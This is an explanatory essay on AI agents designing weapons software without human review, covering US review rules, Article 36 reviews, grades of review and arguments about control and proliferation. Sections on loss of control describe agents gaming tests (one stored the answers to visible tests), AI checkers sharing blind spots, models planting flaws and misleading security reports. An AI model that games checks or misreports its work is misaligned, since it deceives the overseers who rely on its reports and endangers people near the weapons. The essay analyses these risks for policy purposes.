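# AI systems that design weapons and military software without human review: control, proliferation and the argument from rival states

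## What it means for AI to design a weapon without human review

Designing a weapon means turning a military need into a device and the software that runs it. Engineers have long used tools such as calculators and flight simulators, but people made the main choices and others could ask them why. AI systems can now make many of those choices, and they often write, test and revise code faster than anyone can read it. A military, a company or an armed group could therefore field a weapon whose workings no person has examined.

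People disagree about whether letting AI design weapons without human review creates problems of control and proliferation (the spread of weapons to more states and groups) that existing weapons rules don't cover. They also disagree about whether the claim that rival states will design weapons this way anyway defeats the case for restraint, meaning a choice to forbid, limit or slow such design, alone or by agreement. Both questions depend on where in a weapon's development a person normally reviews it, and what that person can see at that point.

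### One drone, from requirements to field updates

One example is a small attack drone of the kind that both armies in Ukraine use in great numbers. Its guidance software steadies the aircraft, steers it and brings it to its target. The stages below follow US practice because the United States publishes its rules, but a wartime workshop may skip half of the stages. A review point is a stage at which work cannot continue until someone approves it.

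Development starts when the units that will fly the drone state how far it must go, in what weather, and what it should do when it loses its radio link. A program manager, who runs the project, turns these needs into requirements that engineers can test against, and a more senior official, the decision authority, approves the plan. The Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* describes the Pentagon's fast route for buying software, which has a separate path for code embedded in weapons. This route has been preferred for weapon software since March 2025, and the decision authority must record in a memorandum why a program uses it. Mistakes at this review point often last through testing, because testers check the drone against the requirements and seldom ask what the requirements left out.

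A drone that will choose its own targets faces an extra review. In 2023 the Department of Defense said that senior officials review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless the weapons meet specific exemptions. This requirement has been loose. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", and that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. A drone whose pilot picks the target does not go through this review, whether a person or an AI wrote its code.

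Engineers next design the software. They divide it into parts (one estimates the drone's position, another keeps the drone level, another follows the target in the camera image) and decide what each part does when another fails. The chief engineer and the program manager's technical staff normally review the design before serious coding begins. At a small firm, the review may be a single meeting.

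A programmer submits each code change as a merge request, which contains the altered lines and an explanation. A second engineer reads it and either accepts it or sends it back. This is the most frequent review point, and the one that AI-written code strains most. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to any function critical to security or safety. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Teams must also treat AI-written code as "unverified input" and record which models they used. Guidance software should count as safety-critical, but someone has to classify each change. The instruction also exempts research and prototype software until it passes into acquisition or operational use, so a new drone's code may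 well be exempt during its first months of development.

The software then flies thousands of simulated flights with gusts, faulty sensors and moving targets. Test engineers set the pass mark and decide whether the software has met it. They can test it only against the weather and failures that somebody thought to put into the model.

Engineers then run hardware tests, first connecting the real flight computer to simulated sensors and later flying the whole drone on a range, where a safety officer can stop the flight. The contractor and the government together run developmental testing, which checks whether the product meets its specification. Operational testing checks whether it works for soldiers in realistic conditions, and the Department of Defense (2024) manual for this testing also covers software embedded in other systems. Government testers judge the results. Under the 2026 instruction,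 they are to accept validated automated test results as evidence if the tests are close enough to real operations.

At approval, the decision authority weighs the test evidence, a cybersecurity official authorises the software to run, and lawyers check that the weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires this legal review of states that have joined the protocol. The official who signs has almost certainly not read the code, and nobody expects them to. The signature still provides some assurance because people lower in the organisation did read the code, and an official who doubts the result can question them.

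Weapon software keeps changing after it is fielded. The enemy changes its jamming, and crews want a fix within days. US programs must deliver new capability at least once a year and may deliver far more often, with testing automated as far as practicable. Each update should go through a shortened round of coding, simulation, testing and approval, and the program manager or a delegate typically decides on release. Pressure to shorten this cycle is older than AI agents. The Defense Innovation Board (2018), a panel of outside advisers, urged the Pentagon to stop requiring a test certificate between development and deployment, and to build automated test environments that run continuously. This was reasonable advice for software that people wrote and other people read. It also meant that policy already favoured automatic checks when machines began writing the code.

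### Digital engineering and AI agents

Digital engineering is the practice of designing and testing a weapon in simulation before building it. WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) describes it as a shift from paper-based to model-based design. Judson (2024) reported in *US Army moves out on digital engineering strategy* that the Army was adopting it to save time and money and to make its systems work together better. People still made the design choices, but because the designs are files and the tests are programs, software can change a design and test it without human involvement.

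An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, with tools that let it take actions such as opening files, running programs and submitting changes. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to keep a drone stable in stronger wind. The agent drafts a change to the control code, runs the simulation, receives a list of failed flights, revises the code and runs the simulation again. It repeats this until the tests pass or it reaches a limit on time or cost. No step in that loop requires a person, so people are involved only where someone has deliberately added a review point.

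The loop drives the code towards passing the tests, but code that passes may still not do what the commander wanted. If an agent also writes the tests, it can build the same misreading of a requirement into both the code and the tests, and the code will then pass despite the error.

Agents also work in teams. The Department of War's *Play*, guidance for military software teams, describes a lead agent that splits a job into requirements analysis, coding, test planning and security review, hands the pieces to other agents and assembles the results. In its worked example, the human technical lead only sets the objective, receives a summary with one security finding flagged for decision, and approves the work with one modification. The example concerns an ordinary software feature, but the same arrangement would work for a weapon's guidance module.

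### Design autonomy and operational autonomy

Most public argument about "autonomous weapons" concerns what a finished weapon does. The US directive on the subject, as the Federation of American Scientists reported when the directive first appeared in 2012, covers a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" once someone has activated it. This is operational autonomy, the degree to which a finished weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. It can vary independently of design autonomy, the degree to which an AI system, rather than a person, makes and approves the choices in the weapon's design.

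Operational autonomy in weapons is decades old. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026) cites the Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, which finds and attacks radar emitters by itself. The same article describes a Swedish test in January 2026 in which a small drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits and launched the drone, and a pilot stood by without intervening. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) notes that people had also drawn the map the drone relied on.

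In a wartime case on 6 July 2026, a Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators believe Russia lets AI choose the final target for such drones. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that the investigators found the object-recognition code unencrypted and still readable in the wreckage. Neither case is evidence of design autonomy, because human programmers could have written and checked every line of code in both drones.

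| | A person chooses each target | The weapon selects and attacks targets itself |
|---|---|---|
| **People design it and review the design** | A drone that engineers built and coded, and that a pilot flies into the target by video link | The Harpy, which searches for radar emitters and attacks them |
| **AI designs it and no person reviews the design** | Hypothetical: agents write and revise the guidance software, and a pilot still picks every target | Hypothetical: agents write both the guidance and the target-selection software, and the drone hunts alone inside a set area |

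A drone designed by AI but piloted by a person is an awkward case for existing policy. By the usual test a human is in control, because a person decides on every attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts three to six people behind a single strike by a video-piloted drone: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer preparing the payload, and a commander deciding whether to strike. None of those jobs includes reading the guidance code. If the software steers the drone towards the wrong vehicle in the last second of flight, the wrong people die even though everyone involved did their job properly.

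Revising the directive may not close this gap. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, and CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that commands weapons as well as the munitions. That would widen the rule considerably, but only in how it covers the operation of weapons. The 2012 directive listed "software coding errors" among the causes of unintended attacks, but its drafters did not have to ask whether a person had written the code. INSS, the US National Defense University's research institute for strategy, argues that anyone who calls a system autonomous should specify which of its functions are autonomous and within what limits. It would help to be equally specific about design, by stating which choices the AI made and who could have refused them.

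### Four grades of review

Human review here means a check by a person who understands the design, has time to examine it and has the power to reject it. In practice, there are roughly four levels of review.

- A person examines every change.
- A person examines a sample of the changes.
- A person approves a summary of the changes.
- Only AI systems check the changes.

Suppose, as a modest hypothetical, that a team of agents produces 400 changes to the guidance software in a day, and that reading one carefully takes fifteen minutes. Reading every change would take 100 hours, a day's work for more than twelve full-time reviewers. One engineer could read a random one in twenty in five hours, but a single dangerous change would have only a 5 percent chance of being in the sample. Reviewers could improve those odds by choosing the riskiest changes, if they could identify them. Approving only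 a summary of the changes would take minutes, even if there were 4,000 of them.

"Without human review" covers both approval of a summary and checking by AI alone. A person who approves a summary sees only a description of the design, probably written by an AI system, and that description will omit any flaw the system missed. An approver who opens the code and reads some of it is sampling. Sampling counts as human review if the reviewer chooses the sample and can stop the release, though strictly only the sampled changes have been reviewed. Examining every change counts if the examination is real, which is hard when one reviewer faces all 400 changes in an eight-hour day and has 72 seconds for each.

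A signature alone may not amount to review. Department of War guidance warns that if reviewers cannot keep pace with the output, the human in the loop provides "compliance theater, not assurance". It advises teams to track how much they review against how much the agents produce, and defines six levels of permission for an agent on a given task. At level 0 the agent only offers advice. At level 2 it proposes a change for a person to apply, and at level 4 it opens a merge request but cannot accept it. At level 5 it merges and deploys alone, which the guidance does not recommend for most environments. The scale sets the agent's permissions and names a role for the human, but it cannot guarantee how well anyone performs that role. If an engineer accepts a level 4 agent's requests without reading them, the agent in effect has level 5 permissions.

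Accountability does not replace human review. The 2026 instruction makes developers fully accountable for AI-generated code, and Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to suggest that personnel could be held responsible if things go badly. This gives developers a reason to check the code carefully but not the time to do it, and it assigns blame only after a failure, when a drone running the code has already flown.

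### Four positions

People disagree about whether AI weapon design without human review is a new problem. One view is that existing weapons reviews and tests are enough, because a dangerous drone will fail them whoever wrote its code. Kurt Jarvis, an Air Force software official, takes a similar position in GovCIO Media's *Air Force Software Official*. He says that AI has not changed the service's engineering standards and that its existing automated pipelines remain the basis for judging AI-written code, though he also calls human oversight essential. The opposing view is that unreviewed design creates a new problem of control and spread, because nobody can answer for a design that nobody understood, and because groups that could never hire a team of weapons engineers may be able to use AI to do the same work.

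Some argue that a state that holds back will only fall behind, because its rivals will build the capability regardless. CSIS reasons this way about autonomy in warfare generally, writing that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from every engagement. Others argue that restraint is worth the disadvantage, because a state that fields weapons it does not understand endangers its own troops and civilians whatever its rivals do. They can draw on *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024), a paper for the UN's disarmament office. The paper argues for precaution on the grounds that little is known about the future risks of military AI and that the duty to obey the law of war stays with humans.

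A person's answer to one of the two questions does not determine their answer to the other. For example, someone can think that unreviewed design is dangerous and new, and still conclude that a country with armed rivals has to do it.

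## The view that existing weapons reviews and tests are enough

People who think existing rules suffice argue that law and testing should treat human and AI designers alike, because what matters to the people near a weapon is what it does. For example, suppose two attack drones run the same guidance software, but engineers wrote one copy and AI agents wrote the other. Both drones will hit and miss the same targets, so a rule that allowed the engineers' drone and banned the agents' drone would protect nobody.

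The law of war mostly works this way already. It forbids weapons that nobody can aim at a military target and weapons that cause needless suffering, whoever drew up the plans. Responsibility for an attack doesn't move either. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, write that command responsibility persists regardless of the technology or its degree of autonomy. Commanders must still verify targets and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. (Assaad and Dorsey don't hold the neutral view themselves, and think legal reviews need to adapt to AI.)

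Human designers also make lethal mistakes. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A small rounding error in the Patriot's human-written timekeeping code had grown over about 100 hours of continuous running, until the radar searched for the Scud in the wrong place. Defenders of the neutral view say that AI-written code should be compared with code like this, and may well prove better.

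US policy goes some way towards treating AI-written and manually written code alike. The Department of War's *DOW Instruction 8430.01, Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) subjects AI-written code, including automated tests, to the "same or similar" review and security testing as manually written code. Some teams appear to apply the checks strictly. GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* quotes a software lead at a naval weapons centre who says that teams reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before production. This suggests that the checks catch many flaws, but the figure doesn't show how many remain in the other 30 percent.

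The comparison of identical drones is weak because it assumes somebody knows the code is identical. An official who approves a real drone knows how it performed in tests and has to guess how it will perform in other situations. Suppose the Pentagon wants 95 percent confidence that the drone attacks the wrong object on fewer than 1 flight in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of *n* flights without an error would be (1 − 0.0001)^*n*. That chance falls below 5 percent only after about 30,000 flights, and nobody will make that many real flights to test one version of the software. A simulator could run them, but the results would depend on how accurate its model is. Officials therefore have to judge the untested cases partly by how the software was written, and engineers know much more about how human programmers fail than about how a new AI model fails.

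US rules already treat authorship as evidence in other settings. Before a program uses a substantial piece of open-source software, the 2026 instruction requires officials to examine who controls the project, how rigorously its members review contributions and whether an adversary could influence it. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a guide for military software teams, notes that the provenance of code differs when an agent writes it. Defenders can accept all of this and say that testers should use authorship to decide where to look harder, but that the weapon must still meet the same standard. This is the most defensible version of the view, but it requires testers to learn how AI designers tend to fail, and somebody must study AI designs closely to find out.

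### What an Article 36 review involves

The duty to review begins when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. "Means" covers equipment and "method" covers how forces use it. A drone that its manufacturer has sold for years is still new to a state buying it for the first time. Because the duty starts at the study stage, lawyers should review a drone when it is a concept and again when it is a finished product.

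The reviewers then work through a set of legal questions.

- Does a treaty that binds the state ban this kind of weapon, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers?
- Does the weapon cause injury or suffering beyond what its military purpose needs?
- Can its users direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects as the law requires?
- Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?

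Most of the work in reviewing a small attack drone goes into the question about targets. Engineers supply data on how often the drone hits the target its operator chose, how it behaves when it loses its link, and how often its tracker locks on to the wrong object. The lawyers judge the drone's normal, expected use and don't have to foresee every misuse. They can approve it, reject it or approve it with limits, such as a ban on its use in towns. None of the review questions concerns who designed the drone.

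Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state. Defence ministry or military lawyers usually conduct the review, with advice from engineers and medical specialists. No outside inspector checks the result, and a state need not publish it. Unal and Richard suggest that governments could also require companies by contract to review their own products. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Assaad and Dorsey say the duty arguably binds such states anyway, as customary law, though scholars dispute this.

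Lawyers generally treat a modified weapon as new if the change alters its function or effects. A stronger battery would rarely count, but software that lets a drone attack people as well as vehicles should. The weapons program's staff usually have to notice that a change matters and tell the lawyers.

Nobody keeps an official count of the states that review weapons. The usual estimate is that around twenty of the more than 170 parties to the protocol have a known standing procedure. The true number may be higher, because some states may review weapons without saying so.

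### What Directive 3000.09 adds

The Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets further checks for American weapons with autonomous functions. Weapons that select and attack targets themselves go through a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

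Before development, the officials verify that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. They also check that the weapon is designed to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or seek further instructions. They need test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for test results under realistic conditions, a completed legal review and arrangements to monitor the weapon in use. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, so the directive favours software that can be changed fast.

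Several kinds of weapon don't need this senior review.

- Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected.
- Some weapons defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, under an operator's supervision. The exemption covers only attacks on objects, such as incoming missiles.
- A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels.
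- Some weapons use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a jammer does.

The semi-autonomous exemption lets a piloted drone skip the senior review, whoever wrote its code. It also covers weapons that steer themselves to the target at the end of their flight, provided an operator chose the target. The duties to test the drone and review its legality still apply. But the directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, so a simple drone that a pilot flies all the way to impact may fall outside it and face only the ordinary rules for buying and testing weapons.

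Besides running the usual developmental and operational tests, testers must try the weapon against realistic enemy countermeasures and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. Once the main operational tests are over, they must check that critical safety features still work after any further change. They use automated tools where feasible and look for new operating states. A drone's operating states might be searching, tracking and attacking. If an update let the drone go straight from searching to attacking, the Pentagon's operational test director could order new tests of the whole weapon.

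Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the senior review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it. Defenders of the existing system can therefore cite good written rules but little public evidence of how officials apply them.

The directive's status in late 2026 is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dated the latest revision to January 2023. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update by 3 September. In late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and recommended that it tighten the definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the 2023 text is the latest version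 known to be public. Congress may also act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a committee vote, which is an early step towards law.

### Safety engineering by level of hazard

The directive requires weapon programs to follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, which engineers use to decide how much checking a piece of software needs. They first list the hazards, such as a warhead that arms too early, and rate how bad each could be. For hardware, they then estimate how often the failure will happen. That works poorly for software, which doesn't wear out and fails whenever it meets the wrong input, so engineers instead assess how much control the software has over the hazard. For a hazard that could kill, the standard requires roughly the following work.

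| Role of the software | Work required |
|---|---|
| Controls the dangerous action directly | Analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing |
| Issues commands, but independent safeguards stand between it and harm | Analysis of the requirements, architecture and design, with in-depth safety testing |
| Supplies information that people use in making decisions | Analysis of the requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing |
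| Has no effect on safety | No safety-specific work |

Guidance software for an armed drone should normally fall into the top row, so someone must analyse the code itself. This requirement is probably the best evidence for the neutral view. The hazard determines the amount of work, and a program that fielded unexamined guidance code would break a rule that predates AI agents. A comparable civil aviation standard, DO-178C, also requires someone other than the author to carry out many of the checks at its strictest level.

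Both standards date from a time when people wrote nearly all such code, and they leave room for tools to do part of the analysis. If one AI agent checks another's work and both run on the same model, the check's independence is doubtful. The 2026 instruction partly addresses this problem by requiring a human to approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions. This rule is not strictly neutral, because it applies only to AI-written code. The instruction also requires periodic, independent government cybersecurity tests, even where automated tests supply much of the evidence.

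### Frequent updates

Few lawyers would call a routine bug fix a new weapon, but thirty small updates could together leave the drone attacking objects nobody considered at approval. The directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. It doesn't define "substantially". Someone also has to compare the current version with the approved one, although it is easier to compare it with last week's. Assaad and Dorsey conclude that one review before deployment is no longer enough for systems that learn and change in use, and that states may need continuous or repeated reviews.

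Defenders reply that lawyers can approve limits and leave the code to engineers. The limits might require a drone to attack only military vehicles, stay inside a marked area and break off if it loses track of its target. Any update that keeps the drone within those limits needs testing but no new legal review. People also die when updates are slow. Engineers had corrected the Patriot's timing error before the Scud struck Dhahran, but the new software reached the base the next day.

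This reply answers the legal objection fairly well, but it relies almost entirely on testing. Strictly, each new version of the software needs its own 30,000 clean flights. Engineers can avoid repeating them by showing that a change affects only one part of the software, but this requires understanding how the parts fit together. When agents have rewritten much of the code, there may be nobody on the team who understands that.

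### Designs that nobody can explain

Article 36 reviewers have to predict what a weapon will do, which is hard if no one can explain how it works. Assaad and Dorsey call models "ill-suited for military decision-making" if nobody can question their reasoning. The directive requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain.

Defenders answer that lawyers review a missile by reading test reports and questioning engineers, and have never worked out its behaviour from circuit diagrams. Doctors likewise prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show they work. This argument is strong for neural networks, such as the part of a drone that recognises vehicles in a camera image. A network consists of a great many numbers that mean little even to the people who trained it, so it is hard to explain regardless of whether a person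 or an AI designed it. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine.

By contrast, people can read ordinary code that agents have written, and the only problem is that nobody has done so. Defenders can say that a reviewer with doubts should order someone to read it. That is sensible, but it means asking for the human review that critics of unreviewed design want.

The comparison with drug trials is also limited because an enemy, unlike a patient, searches for the conditions in which a drone fails. The test evidence may not be independent either. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes AI tools that write and review code and generate test suites and documentation. If an agent builds the same misreading into both the code and the tests, the lawyer could receive a clear, complete report that doesn't show it. The 2026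 instruction requires teams to review AI-written tests as well as AI-written code, which should help if the reviewers are good at finding flaws.

### Planning software and hacking tools

A planning tool that recommends targets can influence who is killed and still escape review. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and people still tend to take that term to mean the drone or munition, which is why CSIS wants a wider definition. The Pentagon's Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and say that such a change should trigger a fresh review. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven's successor, Maven Smart System, a formal program.

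Defenders can reply that Article 36 covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons, so a state that takes the duty seriously can already review targeting software. They can also argue that a review may not be the right remedy. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, two systems Israel used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle have passed a formal Article 36 review, and that the main problem was how the military used them. If so, enforcing commanders' duties better would help more than checking the design more strictly.

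An AI agent that writes guidance code is even further from the usual idea of a weapon. Legally it resembles a compiler or a machine tool, which don't go through weapons reviews. Defenders see no gap here, since the resulting drone is still reviewed. Hacking tools are harder for them to account for. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities entirely, so its requirements for senior review and testing don't apply to a hacking program built by an AI. US lawyers can still review such a program under other rules. Defenders could support extending the directive to cover it without giving up neutrality, but they would have to admit that the present rules leave something out.

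### States and armed groups that review nothing

These checks depend on a government that wants to carry them out. Most parties to the protocol have no known review procedure. Article 36 places no duty on armed groups, although the ban on attacking civilians does bind them. Unal and Richard warn that such groups may accept much lower standards of accuracy and reliability than an army would. A drone that strikes the wrong building one time in five would fail any serious military test, but a group that wants to frighten a city might still use it.

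Defenders reply that a new rule on AI design would do no better. A group that ignores the ban on attacking civilians will also ignore a requirement to review its code, and a state that doesn't review human-designed weapons is unlikely to start with AI-designed ones. This is a good reason not to expect much from a new review rule in these cases. It doesn't show that existing reviews are enough, because a review can stop only the weapons submitted to it. A shortage of engineers, money and parts, rather than weapons reviews, has held most armed groups back.

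## The view that unreviewed AI design is a new problem of control and spread

People who hold this view think that a careless design process can make a weapon dangerous even when everyone who uses it behaves well. One way to separate their claims from the older debate about autonomous weapons is to ask which problems with AI design would remain if every army and armed group obeyed perfect rules on using finished weapons, attacking only lawful targets and only after the right person had approved.

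For example, if an operator deliberately flies a drone into a hospital, perfect rules on use would have prevented the attack, whoever wrote the code. The problem is distinct only when the operator breaks no rule, as when the operator picks a tank and the software steers the drone into the ambulance beside it.

The test doesn't count rules about design that are worded as rules on use, such as "never fire a weapon whose design nobody has reviewed". Otherwise, a lawyer could defeat the test by writing such a rule.

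### How people could lose control of a design

The most basic claim is that agents change a design faster than people can examine it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly code changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. Official procedures don't necessarily slow the work enough for people to read it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) followed a hypothetical targeting program through the Pentagon's fast software route and found no mandatory review gate for human oversight of AI. The Pentagon's September 2026 rule on human approval has probably narrowed the gap for guidance code.

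Another claim is that nobody can explain the design choices. Suppose the drone flies straight on for two seconds after its camera loses the target. The engineer who chose two seconds could say that smoke usually clears in that time, and a colleague would then know to reconsider the number for flights over a town. An agent will also give a reason when asked, but it may compose that reason on the spot. The people working beside the agent may not know either. The same case study cites an experiment in which coding agents helped programmers finish a first task, but the programmers understood the code less well. They lost most of their advantage when they had to extend the program without the agent.

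An AI system can also satisfy a test without serving the purpose behind it, which researchers call reward hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests that checked each feature separately, then ran hidden tests that used the same features in combination. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones, and the gap between the two pass rates grew with the size of the program. Asked to build a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, one agent instead stored the answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table.

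A drone's software could fail in the same way if it handled gusts, a weak radio link and a turning target one at a time but not all together. The gap in *SpecBench* doesn't measure how often agents cheat, since honest mistakes also widen it. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model still had one.

The obvious remedy is to have a second AI system check the first, but the checker may share the designer's blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewing agent with no separate specification can only compare the code with itself. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the more general problem of two models accepting the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, then both accept the same false claim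 at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models check whether updates are safe, and each wrongly accepts 10 percent of the unsafe ones. If their errors are unrelated, both models accept 1 percent of the unsafe updates. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7 percent, so nearly four times as many unsafe updates get through.

Buying the checker from another company may not help much. In tests on simple factual claims, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors grow more alike as the models improve. Other evidence suggests that combining AI reviewers can help. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors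 in psychology papers. Several AI reviewers together caught 93, while the best one alone caught 71. The seven that the group missed were all omissions, which is worrying for weapons because a missing safeguard is also an omission.

An enemy might also plant a flaw on purpose by tampering with a model or with software that the agents reuse, or the model itself might insert one because its training gave it goals that its developers didn't intend. Testing is a weak defense against planted flaws, because a saboteur would choose a trigger that no test includes, so even 30,000 clean flights would not set it off. There is little public evidence that anyone has planted a flaw in AI-written weapons code, so this concern rests mostly on reasoning. But developers can overlook what their models do. The AI company Anthropic did not find an incident from January 2026 until August, after an earlier search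 of its records had missed it.

The last claim about control is that nobody is clearly accountable. In an essay on military AI and the laws of war, Davit Khachatryan argues that responsibility must stay with commanders, engineers and political authorities, because an algorithm cannot stand trial. Few people would disagree, but it can be hard to say which of these parties is at fault. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an agent that writes a confident but misleading security report, which a developer approves without checking properly. The developer, the agent's maker or whoever set the deadline could be blamed for the later failure. A government can settle this by naming one responsible person in advance, but that person may not be able to say what went wrong or which other weapons have the same fault.

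### How AI design could spread weapons

In the forum essay *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Felix Choussat argues that AI will spread weapons in two steps, first by learning to design cheap and lethal ones and then by becoming cheaper itself. He sees the greatest danger in weapons that need rare knowledge but only cheap materials. His main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose biological weapons failed because its members didn't understand the organisms they were growing. Expert advice would help less with a nuclear weapon, because enriching the material is expensive however much the builders know.

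A small attack drone requires both guidance software and physical parts. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes the expertise behind such software as historically "scarce and expensive", and predicts that AI will remove this constraint while materials and manufacturing remain one. By contrast, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) describes the engineering talent for autonomous weapons as "not scarce or restricted", since companies all over the world build AI products.

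Both could be right about different buyers. A state with a technology industry can hire engineers, so AI mostly saves it time and money. An armed group in hiding can't openly recruit control engineers, so AI may give it an ability it never had. The claim about scarce engineers is therefore stronger for small groups than for states, but small groups are also more likely to lack workshops and parts.

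Designs made by people could already be copied as files, so this part of the problem is not new. For instance, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Russian-linked hackers stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. With AI design, the model that makes the designs can be copied too. A stolen design suits particular parts and goes out of date when the enemy changes its jamming. A group with a capable open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, could ask it for a new version, and the developer would have no way to recall the model.

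Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider it futile to restrict hardware in order to stop autonomous weapons from spreading. They note that the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in swarms, needs an onboard computer capable of about 100 trillion operations a second, while US export controls at the time started at 4,800 trillion. This is a good argument about the chips inside a finished weapon, but it applies much less to design, because a model that can write guidance software generally needs far more computing power than the drone that runs it. Export controls might therefore slow the spread of AI that designs weapons, even if they can't stop the spread of the weapons themselves.

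Choussat doubts that any such barrier will last. In a comment on his essay, he says he worries less about companies releasing dangerous models than about the falling cost of training them. The sequel, *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, compares AI with cryptography, which governments nearly monopolised for over thirty years, until ordinary people could afford computers that ran the algorithms. He expects that by the early 2030s leading laboratories will be able to afford a model that matches human scientists, and that by about 2040 the price will have fallen to a few million dollars.

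These dates are speculative and depend on an estimate that such a model needs about 10³⁵ computing operations, far more than any developer has used. They are also a poor guide to drones, because guidance software doesn't require a general artificial scientist, and models in 2026 can already write some of it. The general pattern is more convincing than the dates, because the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability has fallen steadily.

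The remaining claim is that a weapons program that replaces most of its engineers with AI agents has fewer people who might refuse, leak or testify. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 on grounds of conscience. In 1989 the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described a huge biological weapons program that his government had promised not to have. Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that institutional leaders in general depend on people who can walk out, and that automation removes this check.

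A scientist's refusal to work on a weapon is a weak check on its own, since the Manhattan Project continued after Joseph Rotblat left. Testimony from insiders seems more valuable, because other governments can act on it. AI agents leave logs that may be more accurate than a defector's memory, but a person would still have to pass them on. Companies such as Anthropic also block some weapons work on their own services, which partly replaces human refusal, but these blocks don't cover open-weight models that others run.

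### Which claims pass the test

| Claim | What would remain if everyone used finished weapons lawfully | Distinct? |
|---|---|---|
| Designs change too fast to examine | Operators would fly software that nobody had read | Yes |
| Nobody can explain a choice | Engineers would struggle to correct faults safely | Yes |
| The design passes the test but misses the purpose | The drone could hit something its operator didn't choose | Yes |
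| The AI checker shares the designer's blind spots | Flaws would pass both and reach the field | Yes |
| A planted flaw goes unseen | An enemy could disable or misdirect the weapon | Yes |
| Nobody is plainly accountable | Commanders would answer for their orders, but responsibility for design faults would stay unclear | Yes, for design faults |
| Scarce engineers stop being a bottleneck | More groups would own weapons, but none would misuse them | Mostly no |
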